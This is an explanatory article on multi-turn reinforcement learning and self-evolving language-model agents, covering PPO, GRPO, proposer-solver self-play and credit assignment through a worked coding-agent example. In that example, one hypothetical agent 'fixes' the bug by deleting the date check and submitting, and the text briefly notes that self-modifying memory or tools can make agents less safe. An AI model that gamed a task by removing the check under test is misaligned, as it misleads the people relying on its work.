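# Self-evolution and multi-turn reinforcement learning in language-model agents

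## Agents, episodes and rewards

Multi-turn reinforcement learning trains a language model on whole sequences of actions and responses. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict the next piece of text. During training, the model works on a task in an environment such as a software project, a website or a game. It takes an action, receives the result and acts again, sometimes dozens of times, and it usually receives a score only at the end. The training procedure then changes the model to make high-scoring sequences more likely.

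AI developers use multi-turn reinforcement learning to build agents that write software, search the web or operate other programs. These agents can also keep changing after training, through tasks they generate, notes they store or tools they write. Researchers call change that comes from an agent's own experience *self-evolution*. Much of the detailed public evidence comes from small open models with half a billion to about 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and their results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

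### One episode of a coding agent

In this field, an *agent* is a language model that acts in an environment, receives the result and acts again. For example, an agent might have to repair a booking program that refuses every reservation for 29 February. This bug is invented, but the setup comes from *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a study of software agents. The agent works in a sealed-off copy of the project and has five tools, which let it view up to 200 lines of a file, replace a range of lines, run a shell command, run the project's tests, or submit its work.

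An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the first turn to the last. This one starts with the bug report and some instructions. In the first *turn*, the model writes a few lines of reasoning and then a tool call that opens the file containing the date check. The tool call is the *action*. The environment executes it and returns the lines of code, which are the *observation* for the next turn. In the second turn, the agent rewrites the check so that February has 29 days in every fourth year. In the third, it runs the tests, and one fails because the program now accepts 29 February 1900, although 1900 was not a leap year. The failure message is added to the text the model continues from. In the fourth turn, the agent adds the exception for century years. In the fifth, it runs the tests again and they pass, and in the sixth it submits.

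When the agent submits its work, the episode ends and the system runs another test suite that the agent could not access. This suite is the *grader*, the part of the system that assigns the *reward*, which here is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The tests that the agent ran during the episode gave it information but no reward. Graders can also give partial credit. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) define both kinds of reward for a coding agent. A repair that passes nine out of ten tests earns 0.9 with partial credit and 0 without it. They train with the all-or-nothing reward because, they argue, partial credit may reward progress in the wrong direction.

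The full record of an episode, with its observations, reasoning, actions and rewards, is the *trajectory*. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, write it as

$$\tau = (x, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_T, a_T)$$

where $x$ is the task, each $o$ an observation and each $a$ an action. The largest number of turns that the agent may take is its *interaction budget*, and budgets differ enormously between experiments. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, allowed five turns in small games, while Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, allowed 300 for repairs to real software.

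### From language model to policy

Language models handle text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole action is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A model with parameters $\theta$ is therefore a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The probability of an action $a$ after a history $h$ is written $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$. Training has to change these probabilities. After the failed test, for example, the booking agent might add the century rule in 30% of attempts, run the same tests again in 10%, and do something else in the rest.

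It does so with a *policy gradient*. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common estimator, which in the notation used here is

$$\hat g = \operatorname{mean}_t \left[ \hat A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make action $a_t$ more likely. The *advantage* $\hat A_t$ measures how much better the action did than a baseline. It sets the sign and size of the change, so a positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and one near zero barely changes its probability. The training program averages over a batch of sampled actions, moves the parameters a small step along $\hat g$, and generates new trajectories with the updated model.

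Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that subtracting a baseline from the reward in REINFORCE, one of the earliest policy-gradient algorithms, reduces the noise of the gradient estimate. Suppose an agent already solves a task nine times in ten, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. With raw rewards, only the successes contribute to the update. With a baseline of 0.9, each success counts for 0.1 and the failure for −0.9, so the failure has more weight than any single success. Subtracting the baseline does not change the average direction of the update, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action.

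### One answer or many turns

In single-answer training, the prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the model writes one response and the grader scores it. Zhang and colleagues formalise this as a one-step decision process. The episode ends with the response, so nothing the model writes can affect a later input. In Wang and colleagues' formulation, single-answer training maximises the expected reward $R(s,a)$ of a response $a$ to a prompt $s$, while multi-turn RL maximises the expected reward $R(\tau)$ of an entire trajectory $\tau$.

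The practical difference is that the agent's actions affect which inputs it receives next. The booking agent received the message about 1900 only because it had run the tests. If it had submitted after its first edit, no such message would have appeared, and training could not have taught it how to respond to one. Updating the policy therefore also changes the situations it learns from next. The agent must also act on incomplete information, since 200 lines of one file are only part of the project, and some environments can respond differently to the same action.

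The policy-gradient formula still applies. The probability of a trajectory is a product in which the policy supplies a factor for each action and the environment supplies a factor for each observation. Only the policy's factors depend on the parameters $\theta$, so the environment's factors drop out of the gradient of the logarithm. Masking the environment's text during training applies the same principle. Pu and colleagues, for example, let the gradient flow only through tokens that the agent wrote. Choosing the advantage is the hard part, because a single reward after six turns does not show which turn led to it.

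### PPO, GRPO and a group of four

*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced, obtains its baseline from a second model. This *critic* learns to predict, from any point in an episode, how much reward is still to come. If it predicts 0.4 before the booking agent adds the century rule and 0.7 afterwards, that turn receives credit of roughly 0.3. The exact quantity for one step is

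$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that step, $V$ the critic's prediction and $\gamma$ a factor that discounts later rewards. PPO adds up the current and later values of $\delta$, with shrinking weights, to get the advantage. In language models this usually happens token by token.

The critic is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), points out that it is typically another model of about the same size as the policy, and that a reward on the last token alone makes it difficult to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO does without one. It samples a group of $n$ attempts at the same task and uses their mean reward as the baseline:

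$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

With an outcome reward, every token the model wrote in attempt $i$ gets the same advantage. *FC-SWE* (2026) describes recent practice for coding agents as sampling several trajectories per software issue, testing the resulting patches and comparing the final rewards within the group.

If four copies of the booking agent attempt the repair and only the first succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The deviations from the mean are 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. The squared deviations average 0.1875, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, about 0.433. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about 1.73 for the successful trajectory and about −0.58 for each failed one. The update makes everything the first agent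 wrote more likely, including any wasted turns, and makes everything the other three wrote somewhat less likely.

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.433 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | – |
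| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Some implementations divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when computing the standard deviation, as *Li²SAO* does (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The standard deviation in the first row is then 0.5 and the advantages are 1.5 and −0.5. Changing the divisor changes the size of the step but not its direction.

When all four rewards are equal, every deviation from the mean is zero, and so is the standard deviation. Programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is zero. The group gives no task signal, whether all four agents succeeded or all four failed. Pu and colleagues calculate that if each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group of $n$ contains both successes and failures with probability $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$. For a hard task with a 5% success rate, that is about 19% with four attempts, 34% with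 eight and 81% with 32, so small groups waste most of their attempts at hard tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Doing so multiplies the deviations by 2.31 in the group with one success and by only 2 in the evenly split group, so it gives extra weight to tasks where nearly all attempts end the same way. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias and discusses a proposal to drop the division. Dropping it would give less weight to hard questions with only a few correct answers, which may be the ones a model can learn most from.

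### Restraints on the update

PPO and GRPO add terms to the formula above to restrain the policy's updates. *Clipping* removes the gain from changing a token's probability too much in one round, for example above 1.2 times its old value when the advantage is positive or below 0.8 times when the advantage is negative. The *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between probability distributions, penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model, often a copy saved before training. The *entropy bonus* adds a small reward for varied output, so that the policy keeps trying alternatives.

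Clipping has a large effect on performance. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. The other two terms are more optional. Wang and colleagues used a slight entropy bonus, while Pu and colleagues used a KL penalty and no entropy bonus. Neither term depends on the reward, so a group with four equal rewards can still change the model, though not towards solving the task.

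### From maths answers to agents

PPO was first used on simulated robots and video games, and developers later adopted it to train language models on human preferences. *DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to mathematics in early 2024, sampling 64 answers per question, and accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Reinforcement learning on single answers became prominent in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The paper's first model, R1-Zero, learned without first training on worked examples. A set of rules checked its maths answers against known solutions and ran its code against test cases. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

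Software projects already come with tests, so agents could be graded in a similar way. Within months, Wang and colleagues applied PPO and GRPO to multi-turn tasks, using models of 0.5 billion parameters in three small games and one of 3 billion in a simulated online shop. They found that performance often improved early in training and then collapsed. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training agents to repair real software with a shell, an editing command and a submit command much like those of the booking agent. By February 2026, a 14-billion-parameter model that Pu and colleagues had trained using GRPO with outcome rewards alone led the public leaderboard for AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday applications by writing code.

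Longer tasks have also led researchers to use a critic again. GRPO cannot train on a group of attempts until the slowest one finishes, and by then the model may have been updated since it produced the earliest ones. Hou and colleagues therefore train on one trajectory per task, with a critic as the baseline. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, their 30-billion-parameter model solved 29.8%, against 27.0% with a stabilised form of GRPO and 23.0% before training. Bai and colleagues compared GRPO with a lighter version of this method on a 4-billion-parameter model. GRPO stayed ahead on single-answer maths, by 1.7 percentage points at the end. On maths problems that the model solved over several turns with a Python tool, the critic-based method started 6.0 points behind and finished 1.4 points ahead. These are modest margins on small models, but at least one large developer,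 Z.ai, has used Hou and colleagues' method to train a much larger one, the 750-billion-parameter open model GLM-5.2. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a further reason for the company's switch from GRPO to PPO: the tasks ran so long that the team had to split attempts into pieces, and it could not easily average the rewards of the pieces.

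## What "self-evolution" means

Researchers use the term *self-evolution* for several processes. Wang and colleagues used it for multi-turn RL, in which training updates a model's weights on trajectories that the model itself produced. *T²PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) still uses it this way. Other researchers apply it to models that generate their own tasks, or to agents that rewrite their notes and tools while their weights stay fixed.

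Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, offer a general definition. They describe an agent as four components that can change: the model, its memory, its tools and its *workflow*, which is the arrangement of steps, or of several cooperating models, for carrying out a task. After each episode, an update rule changes one or more of these components. With $c$ for the components, $\tau$ for the trajectory and $r$ for the feedback, the rule is

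$$c' = f(c, \tau, r)$$

The feedback can come from the environment or from the agent's critique of its own work. Because the update happens after the episode, the definition excludes adaptation during an episode, which is sometimes also called self-evolution.

| Process | What changes | Source of feedback | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the agent's own trajectories | The weights | A grader that people set up | Until further training |
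| Generating tasks or opponents | The weights, and what the model trains on | A program, a vote among the model's answers, or the result of a game | Until further training |
| Rewriting memory, tools or workflow | Files, code and instructions around the model | Results of earlier tasks, or the agent's own critique | Until someone deletes or replaces them |
| Adapting within one context | The text that the model continues from | Observations during the episode | Until the context ends |

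Systems that rewrite memory, tools or workflow vary widely. One coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested summarises strategies from its past attempts and applies them to new bugs. Another system they tested stores successful and failed trajectories and retrieves the relevant ones for each new task. A third runs candidate workflows and compares their results to find better ones. Such changes can make an agent less safe even though its weights stay the same.

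### Three hard cases

Suppose that before submitting its repair, the booking agent writes a file advising it to check century years and rerun the date tests after every edit. The next session starts with an empty context, and the agent reads the file. This is a change to memory. Without the file, the lesson would have disappeared with the first session's context, and deleting the file removes the lesson. A researcher can measure what lasted by comparing a new session that has the file with one that doesn't.

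If a developer later trains the model on those notes, deleting the file no longer removes the lesson, because it is now in the weights. This still counts as *self*-evolution if the model wrote the notes itself. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that a stronger model that sets and grades tasks for a weaker one is performing *distillation*, the transfer of ability from one model to another. By the same reasoning, training a small model on a large model's notes is also distillation.

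An agent that explores within an episode combines a lasting change in its weights with a temporary one in its context. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on games that included Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. In one game, a model noted in its reasoning that its opponent had held the king in both earlier rounds, and considered betting on that basis. The habit of looking for patterns would carry over to new games because training had changed the weights, but the information about this opponent was only in the context and would be lost when a new game began. In a session that never resets, though, this kind of adaptation can last as long as a stored note.

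### Continual learning and AI research

*Continual learning* means learning from a stream of new data, from any source, without losing earlier abilities. A company that updates a model every month on recent news articles is attempting continual learning, even if the model never acts in an environment. A self-evolving agent, by contrast, learns from its own experience, and it may forget old skills as it gains new ones.

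Some AI systems do AI research. They design experiments, write training code or invent algorithms, often for models other than themselves. In the notation above, a self-evolving agent changes its components $c$ through an update rule $f$ that its designers wrote, whereas an AI researcher, human or artificial, can change $f$. Self-evolution and AI research overlap when an agent improves the procedure that will train its own successor.

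### The loop of proposer, solver and grader

Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of tasks, each with a reliable check for success. Writing them takes time. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) cites a project that spent five months of human effort generating data. A model that generates its own tasks takes over much of this work.

A *proposer* writes a task, a *solver* attempts it several times, and a grader scores each attempt. The proposer and solver can be one model with two different prompts, or two copies that train separately. *CompassPlay* (2026) defines the solve rate of a task $x$ over $k$ attempts as

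$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} v(x, y_j)$$

where $v$ is 1 if the grader accepts attempt $y_j$ and 0 otherwise. The solver trains to be right more often, while the proposer trains on a reward that depends on the solve rate. This reward keeps the tasks from becoming too easy. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains search agents in this way, simple questions earn the proposer less as the solver improves, which encourages questions that take more steps to answer.

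Researchers often call the whole arrangement *self-play*, a term from programs that learned games such as Go by playing against themselves. In those programs, a copy of the model served as the opponent instead of supplying tasks.

### Why tasks of middling difficulty teach most

The proposer's reward has to avoid two extremes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that a proposer rewarded only when the solver fails will end up proposing unsolvable noise, while one rewarded only when the solver succeeds will produce trivial tasks. The solver learns little from either, since GRPO gets no task signal when every attempt in a group earns the same reward.

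If the solver succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of its reward is $p(1-p)$. This is 0 when the solver always fails or always succeeds, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $p = 0.5$. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, connect the variance to learning through a bound from earlier work:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S \,\|\, S^*) \ge \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

The left side measures how far the current solver $S$ is from an optimal one, $S^*$, and $\beta$ is a constant controlling how strongly training encourages varied output. The guaranteed room for improvement is therefore largest when the solver succeeds half the time. This is a reason to aim for a 50% success rate, though the bound does not show how much of that possible improvement a training step will achieve.

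Huang and colleagues give the proposer a reward of $1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use $1 - p$ instead, and set the reward to 0 if all attempts fail or all succeed. Their formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver almost never solves, although they describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

| Correct attempts out of ten | Reward variance | Proposer reward that peaks at one half | Proposer reward that falls with success |
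|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Difficulty also doesn't fully show what a task teaches. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects that the reward peaking at one half measures how confused the solver is, not whether the task would teach it to use tools. A badly worded question can also confuse a solver. *CompassPlay* therefore rewards the proposer for where its tasks move the solver rather than for their difficulty.

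### Tasks that a program can check

Zhao and colleagues trained one model to both propose and solve small programming puzzles, using Python to check the answers. Some puzzles give the solver a program and an input and ask for the output. Others ask for an input that would produce a given output, or for a program that fits several examples. In the first two types, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to obtain the output. The system accepts the puzzle only if the program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output when run twice. The researchers supplied only one example, a function that returns its input unchanged.

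A 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the training that produced the gain used only code. The best earlier model in the comparison, which started from a different model and was trained on 57,000 curated examples, scored 48.6.

Training the proposer contributed little to this kind of gain. In a separate test on a general 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the average from 39.8 to 46.8. Training only the solver still raised it to 45.4. The model could already write useful puzzles, and most of the improvement came from training the solver on them.

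### Answers that a vote must check

Huang and colleagues removed the external grader. They made two copies of one model and trained them in turn, one to write mathematics questions and the other, the solver, to answer them. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. The system keeps only those of the 8,000 candidate questions per round on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The solver then earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the most common one.

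After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9. With an untrained proposer it reached only 45.0, so training the proposer accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the share was about a third. The benefit of training the proposer evidently depends on the model and the type of task.

Both experiments used tasks that the solver answers in a single response. *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extends the voting method to a solver that can write Python code, receive the result and continue reasoning before it answers. The proposer earns an extra reward when its tasks lead the solver to use the tool, up to four calls per attempt. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 49.2 in mathematics without the tool or training, 53.2 with the tool alone and 58.2 after training, so the training added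 5.0 points.

### Opponents in place of tasks

In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, a single model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game. The games are *zero-sum*, meaning one player's reward is the negative of the other's, and players receive rewards only at the end of a game. This setup needs no proposer because the opponent improves along with the player. Both early and late in training, the model won between 51% and 52% of games against a copy of itself from 16 training steps earlier. A model that trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores stopped improving once it had found strategies that beat that opponent.

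Playing both sides also complicates calculating the advantage. In tic-tac-toe, the player who moves first wins more often, even when both play equally well. The researchers therefore kept a separate baseline for each role in each game. If the first player's average reward is 0.4 and the second's is −0.4, a win for the first player has an advantage of 0.6 instead of 1, and the second player's loss has an advantage of −0.6 instead of −1. Without the separate baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

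Training on the games also improved performance on unrelated problems. A 4-billion-parameter base model that had not been trained to follow instructions improved from 34.0 to 44.5 on eight reasoning benchmarks. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 game trajectories from a larger model raised its score to 39.7. But a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs gained only 1.4 points, from 60.4 to 61.8. Models that have already had extensive reasoning training, as frontier systems have, may therefore gain much less from such games than base models do.

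### How the loop stalls or drifts

Self-generated training often improves a model for a few rounds and then makes it worse. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round. A 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds, then its score fell from 49.1 to 46.5 in the fourth. Larger models began to decline later, but every model tested eventually did.

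Errors in the voted answers are one likely cause. As the questions became harder, the share of voted answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds, with GPT-4o as the judge. On a different sample, with Gemini as the judge, it fell from 71% to 49%. *CoVerRL* describes a *consensus trap*, in which rewarding agreement makes a model's answers less varied, until it confidently repeats the same mistakes and voting can no longer expose them.

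However, wrong labels do not explain the whole decline. The smallest model began to get worse when 71% of its labels were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. When one model filled both roles, its performance peaked after one round, and fewer of its labels were correct in every round than with two separate models. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote. Zhao and colleagues also used a single model, but they checked its answers with Python, so overconfidence could not corrupt the labels.

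Another cause is that the questions become repetitive. Huang and colleagues penalised questions that shared much of their wording with others in the same batch, and removing this penalty lowered mathematics scores by 3.3 points. However, *R-Diverse* (2026) found that questions can still return in later rounds, and that differently worded questions can require the same reasoning. The penalty catches neither. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the proposer in Huang and colleagues' system stagnates early and that standard measures of wording do not detect this. Restricting which tokens the proposer could use kept its questions varied for the whole run.

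Liu, Qi and colleagues give a more general explanation. They argue that each round must supply more *learnable information*, meaning structure that the current model can absorb and reuse. To define it, they look for the model $P$, within a fixed budget of size and computation, that gives the shortest total description of the training data $X$:

$$\min_P \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

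The length of the best model, $|P|$, measures the structure in the data, and the second term measures what that model cannot predict. A thousand variants of a function that returns its input contain little structure and little unpredictability, while random strings are almost entirely unpredictable. Useful tasks have structure that the solver has not yet learned but can learn.

A proposer and a solver with the same weights can create such tasks because some problems are easier to set than to solve. In one type of Python puzzle, for example, the proposer picks an input and runs the program, and the solver has to find an input that gives the same output. But this process draws on information already in the weights. Liu, Qi and colleagues conclude that lasting progress also needs larger models or more computation, and new information from outside.

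Several systems now add such information or keep more of it between rounds. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes some that write questions from documents or labelled examples, and one that combines weight updates with memory by turning failed searches into stored skills for the solver. Its own method records recurring causes of error and generates new questions about them. *Explorer-Zero* lets the proposer act in the environment before setting a task, and grades the solver by the environment's final state. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that evolves with the proposer and solver.

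### The dispute over the name

One objection to the term "self-evolution" is that people make the most important choices. Zhao and colleagues chose Python as the grader, the types of puzzle, the filters and both reward formulas. Huang and colleagues wrote a prompt that asks for competition problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, people supplied the games and the rules for scoring them. Even in Shao and colleagues' definition, designing a self-evolving agent means constructing its update rule.

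The agent still determines what it learns from, because its trajectories are what Wang and colleagues call the "core training material". Two copies of the booking agent that make different early choices will train on different data. The environment's builders did not write those trajectories and could not have predicted them in detail.

This reply is correct, but it applies to nearly all reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 also learned from answers it had generated itself. For weight updates on tasks written by people, "self-evolution" therefore adds little to "reinforcement learning". The term is more informative when the model also writes the tasks, since its own output then determines both the problems and the attempts. Liu, Qi and colleagues are stricter, saying that many proposals that claim self-evolution are better understood as self-play. They reserve "self-evolution" for loops in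 which one model proposes, solves and grades the tasks, and in which learnable information keeps growing. But a model that grades its own work can reinforce its own errors, as the falling accuracy of Huang and colleagues' voted labels illustrates.

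## Rewarding a whole episode and finding which turn earned it

Wang and colleagues write the objective of single-answer training as

$$J_{\text{step}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[R(s,a)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of prompts. Their multi-turn framework, StarPO (State-Thinking-Actions-Reward Policy Optimization), maximises the expected total reward of an episode instead. For a task $x$, this is

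$$J_{\text{StarPO}}(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} P_\theta(\tau \mid x)\, R(\tau)$$

where $P_\theta(\tau \mid x)$ is the probability of the trajectory $\tau$ and $R(\tau)$ is its total reward. The booking agent's test runs earn nothing themselves, but they raise this expected total if the results help the agent fix the bug.

### From a trajectory to its tokens

The probability of a trajectory depends on the environment as well as the policy, and the policy's part breaks down into tokens:

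$$P_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\; \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t), \qquad \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) = \prod_j \pi_\theta(a_{t,j} \mid h_t, a_{t,<j})$$

Here $h_t$ is everything in the context before action $a_t$, and $a_{t,j}$ is the action's $j$-th token. (The first observation depends only on the task.) Only the policy's factors contribute to the gradient, which is

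$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) \sum_t \sum_j \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,j} \mid h_t, a_{t,<j})\right]$$

The same number, $R(\tau)$, multiplies the term for every token, and so does the group advantage that GRPO uses in its place.

### One score for every turn

*Credit assignment* means working out which actions caused a result. In the earlier group of four booking agents, only the first succeeds. All four make the first edit and receive the message that the program accepts 29 February 1900.

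- The first agent runs the same tests again, which wastes a turn. It then adds the century rule, tests it and submits.
- The second adds the century rule, but then tidies the file, deletes a line that the program needs and submits without testing.
- The third submits at once.
- The fourth removes the date check altogether and submits.

GRPO gives every token in the first trajectory an advantage of 1.73 and every token in the others −0.58. It therefore reinforces the useless repeated test run as much as the century-rule edit that fixed the bug, and it penalizes the same edit in the second trajectory. If the trajectories are equally long, the edit gets a total of 1.73 − 0.58 = 1.15 across the group, so the update reinforces it less than the repeated test run, which gets 1.73.

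Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, show how this happens by splitting a trajectory's score into three parts:

$$R - \mu = (R - Q) + (Q - V) + (V - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward from the start of the task, $V$ is the expected reward just before the turn, and $Q$ is the expected reward once the agent has chosen its action. Only $Q - V$ is the turn's own advantage. Suppose the agent succeeds 25% of the time from the start, 40% once it has the message about 1900, and 70% once it has added the century rule.

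| Turn | Later events, $R - Q$ | This turn, $Q - V$ | Earlier events, $V - \mu$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated test run, successful attempt | 0.60 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Century rule, successful attempt | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Century rule, failed attempt | −0.70 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.25 |

In the last row, a turn that raised the chance of success by 30 percentage points gets a negative score because of what the agent did afterwards.

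Over many episodes, these errors tend to cancel. The term $V - \mu$ depends on the situation and not on the action, so it drops out of the average gradient just as a baseline does. Li and colleagues describe it as a bias, and it does distort the estimate for a single turn. The main drawback of a shared score is noise, so the agent needs more episodes to make the same progress.

Finding which turn earned the reward is harder in longer episodes, where most turns are routine and a few decide the result. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, cites a software set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with a single answer, but notes that length alone does not imply a universal multiplier.

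Until enough episodes accumulate, an agent can pick up useless habits that happened to accompany success and drop useful steps that happened to precede failure. Steps that gather information are especially vulnerable, because opening one more file can be the right choice given what the agent knows, even if the attempt then fails. An outcome reward also gives the agent little reason to avoid wasted turns, since they don't lower the reward unless they use up the interaction budget. Even so, *TAPO* (2026) notes that recent methods usually give each step the advantage of its whole trajectory.

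### A critic for whole turns

PPO's critic can distinguish between turns because it predicts future reward at every token. But in a long episode, information about the final reward has to travel back through thousands of these predictions. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to solve this problem, trained a critic that makes predictions for whole turns rather than individual tokens.

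The critic has two parts. One predicts $Q(s,a)$, the reward to expect after the complete response $a$ in situation $s$. The other predicts $V(s)$, the average of $Q$ over the responses that the current policy would write there. Training moves each prediction of $Q$ towards

$$r + \gamma V(s')$$

where $r$ is the turn's immediate reward and $s'$ the next situation. The difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ then serves as the reward for writing that turn, and an ordinary policy gradient applies it to the turn's tokens. With accurate predictions, the booking agent would get 0 for repeating the tests and 0.3 for adding the century rule, even in the attempt that failed.

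Zhou and colleagues also prove worst-case bounds on the error in the estimated advantages. The bound for a token-level critic is larger by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. For turns of up to 64 tokens and $\gamma = 0.95$, the factor is 7.6.

In one experiment, an agent had up to twenty yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden word from a list of 157, and it lost a point for each turn it took. ArCHer reached an average score of −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples, while PPO needed more than 100,000. This hundredfold gain reflects both better credit assignment and more reuse of data, because ArCHer trains repeatedly on stored interactions while PPO discards them after each update. The policy was a version of GPT-2 with about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, although a 7-billion-parameter model learned an easier version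 of the game even faster.

Using a critic has drawbacks. ArCHer requires additional value models, a large store of past interactions and an initial period for the critic to become accurate. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the latest 48 trajectories, training became unstable. Wang and colleagues found that PPO outperformed GRPO in two of their small games but not in Frozen Lake, where moves have partly random results. They suspect that this randomness made the predictions of PPO's critic unreliable.

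### Comparing actions from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, obtain credit for individual turns without a critic. Their method, GiGPO, relies on the fact that several attempts at one task often pass through the same state, such as the same web page or room. After the attempts finish, the program collects all the actions that agents took from each repeated state. It gives each action a discounted return,

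$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

so that success soon after an action counts for more than success many turns later. Subtracting the average return for that state gives a step advantage $A^S$. The advantage used in training is

$$A = A^E + \omega A^S$$

where $A^E$ is the advantage of the whole trajectory, as in GRPO, and $\omega$ is a weight that Feng and colleagues set to 1.

The four booking attempts all reach the same state, with the same edited file and the same failed test. The first agent visits this state twice because rerunning the tests changes nothing, so there are five actions to compare. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and no division by the standard deviation, the step advantages are as follows.

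| Action from the shared state | Attempt | Discounted return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same tests again | 1 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Add the century rule | 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Add the century rule | 2 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Submit at once | 3 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Remove the date check | 4 | 0 | −0.35 |

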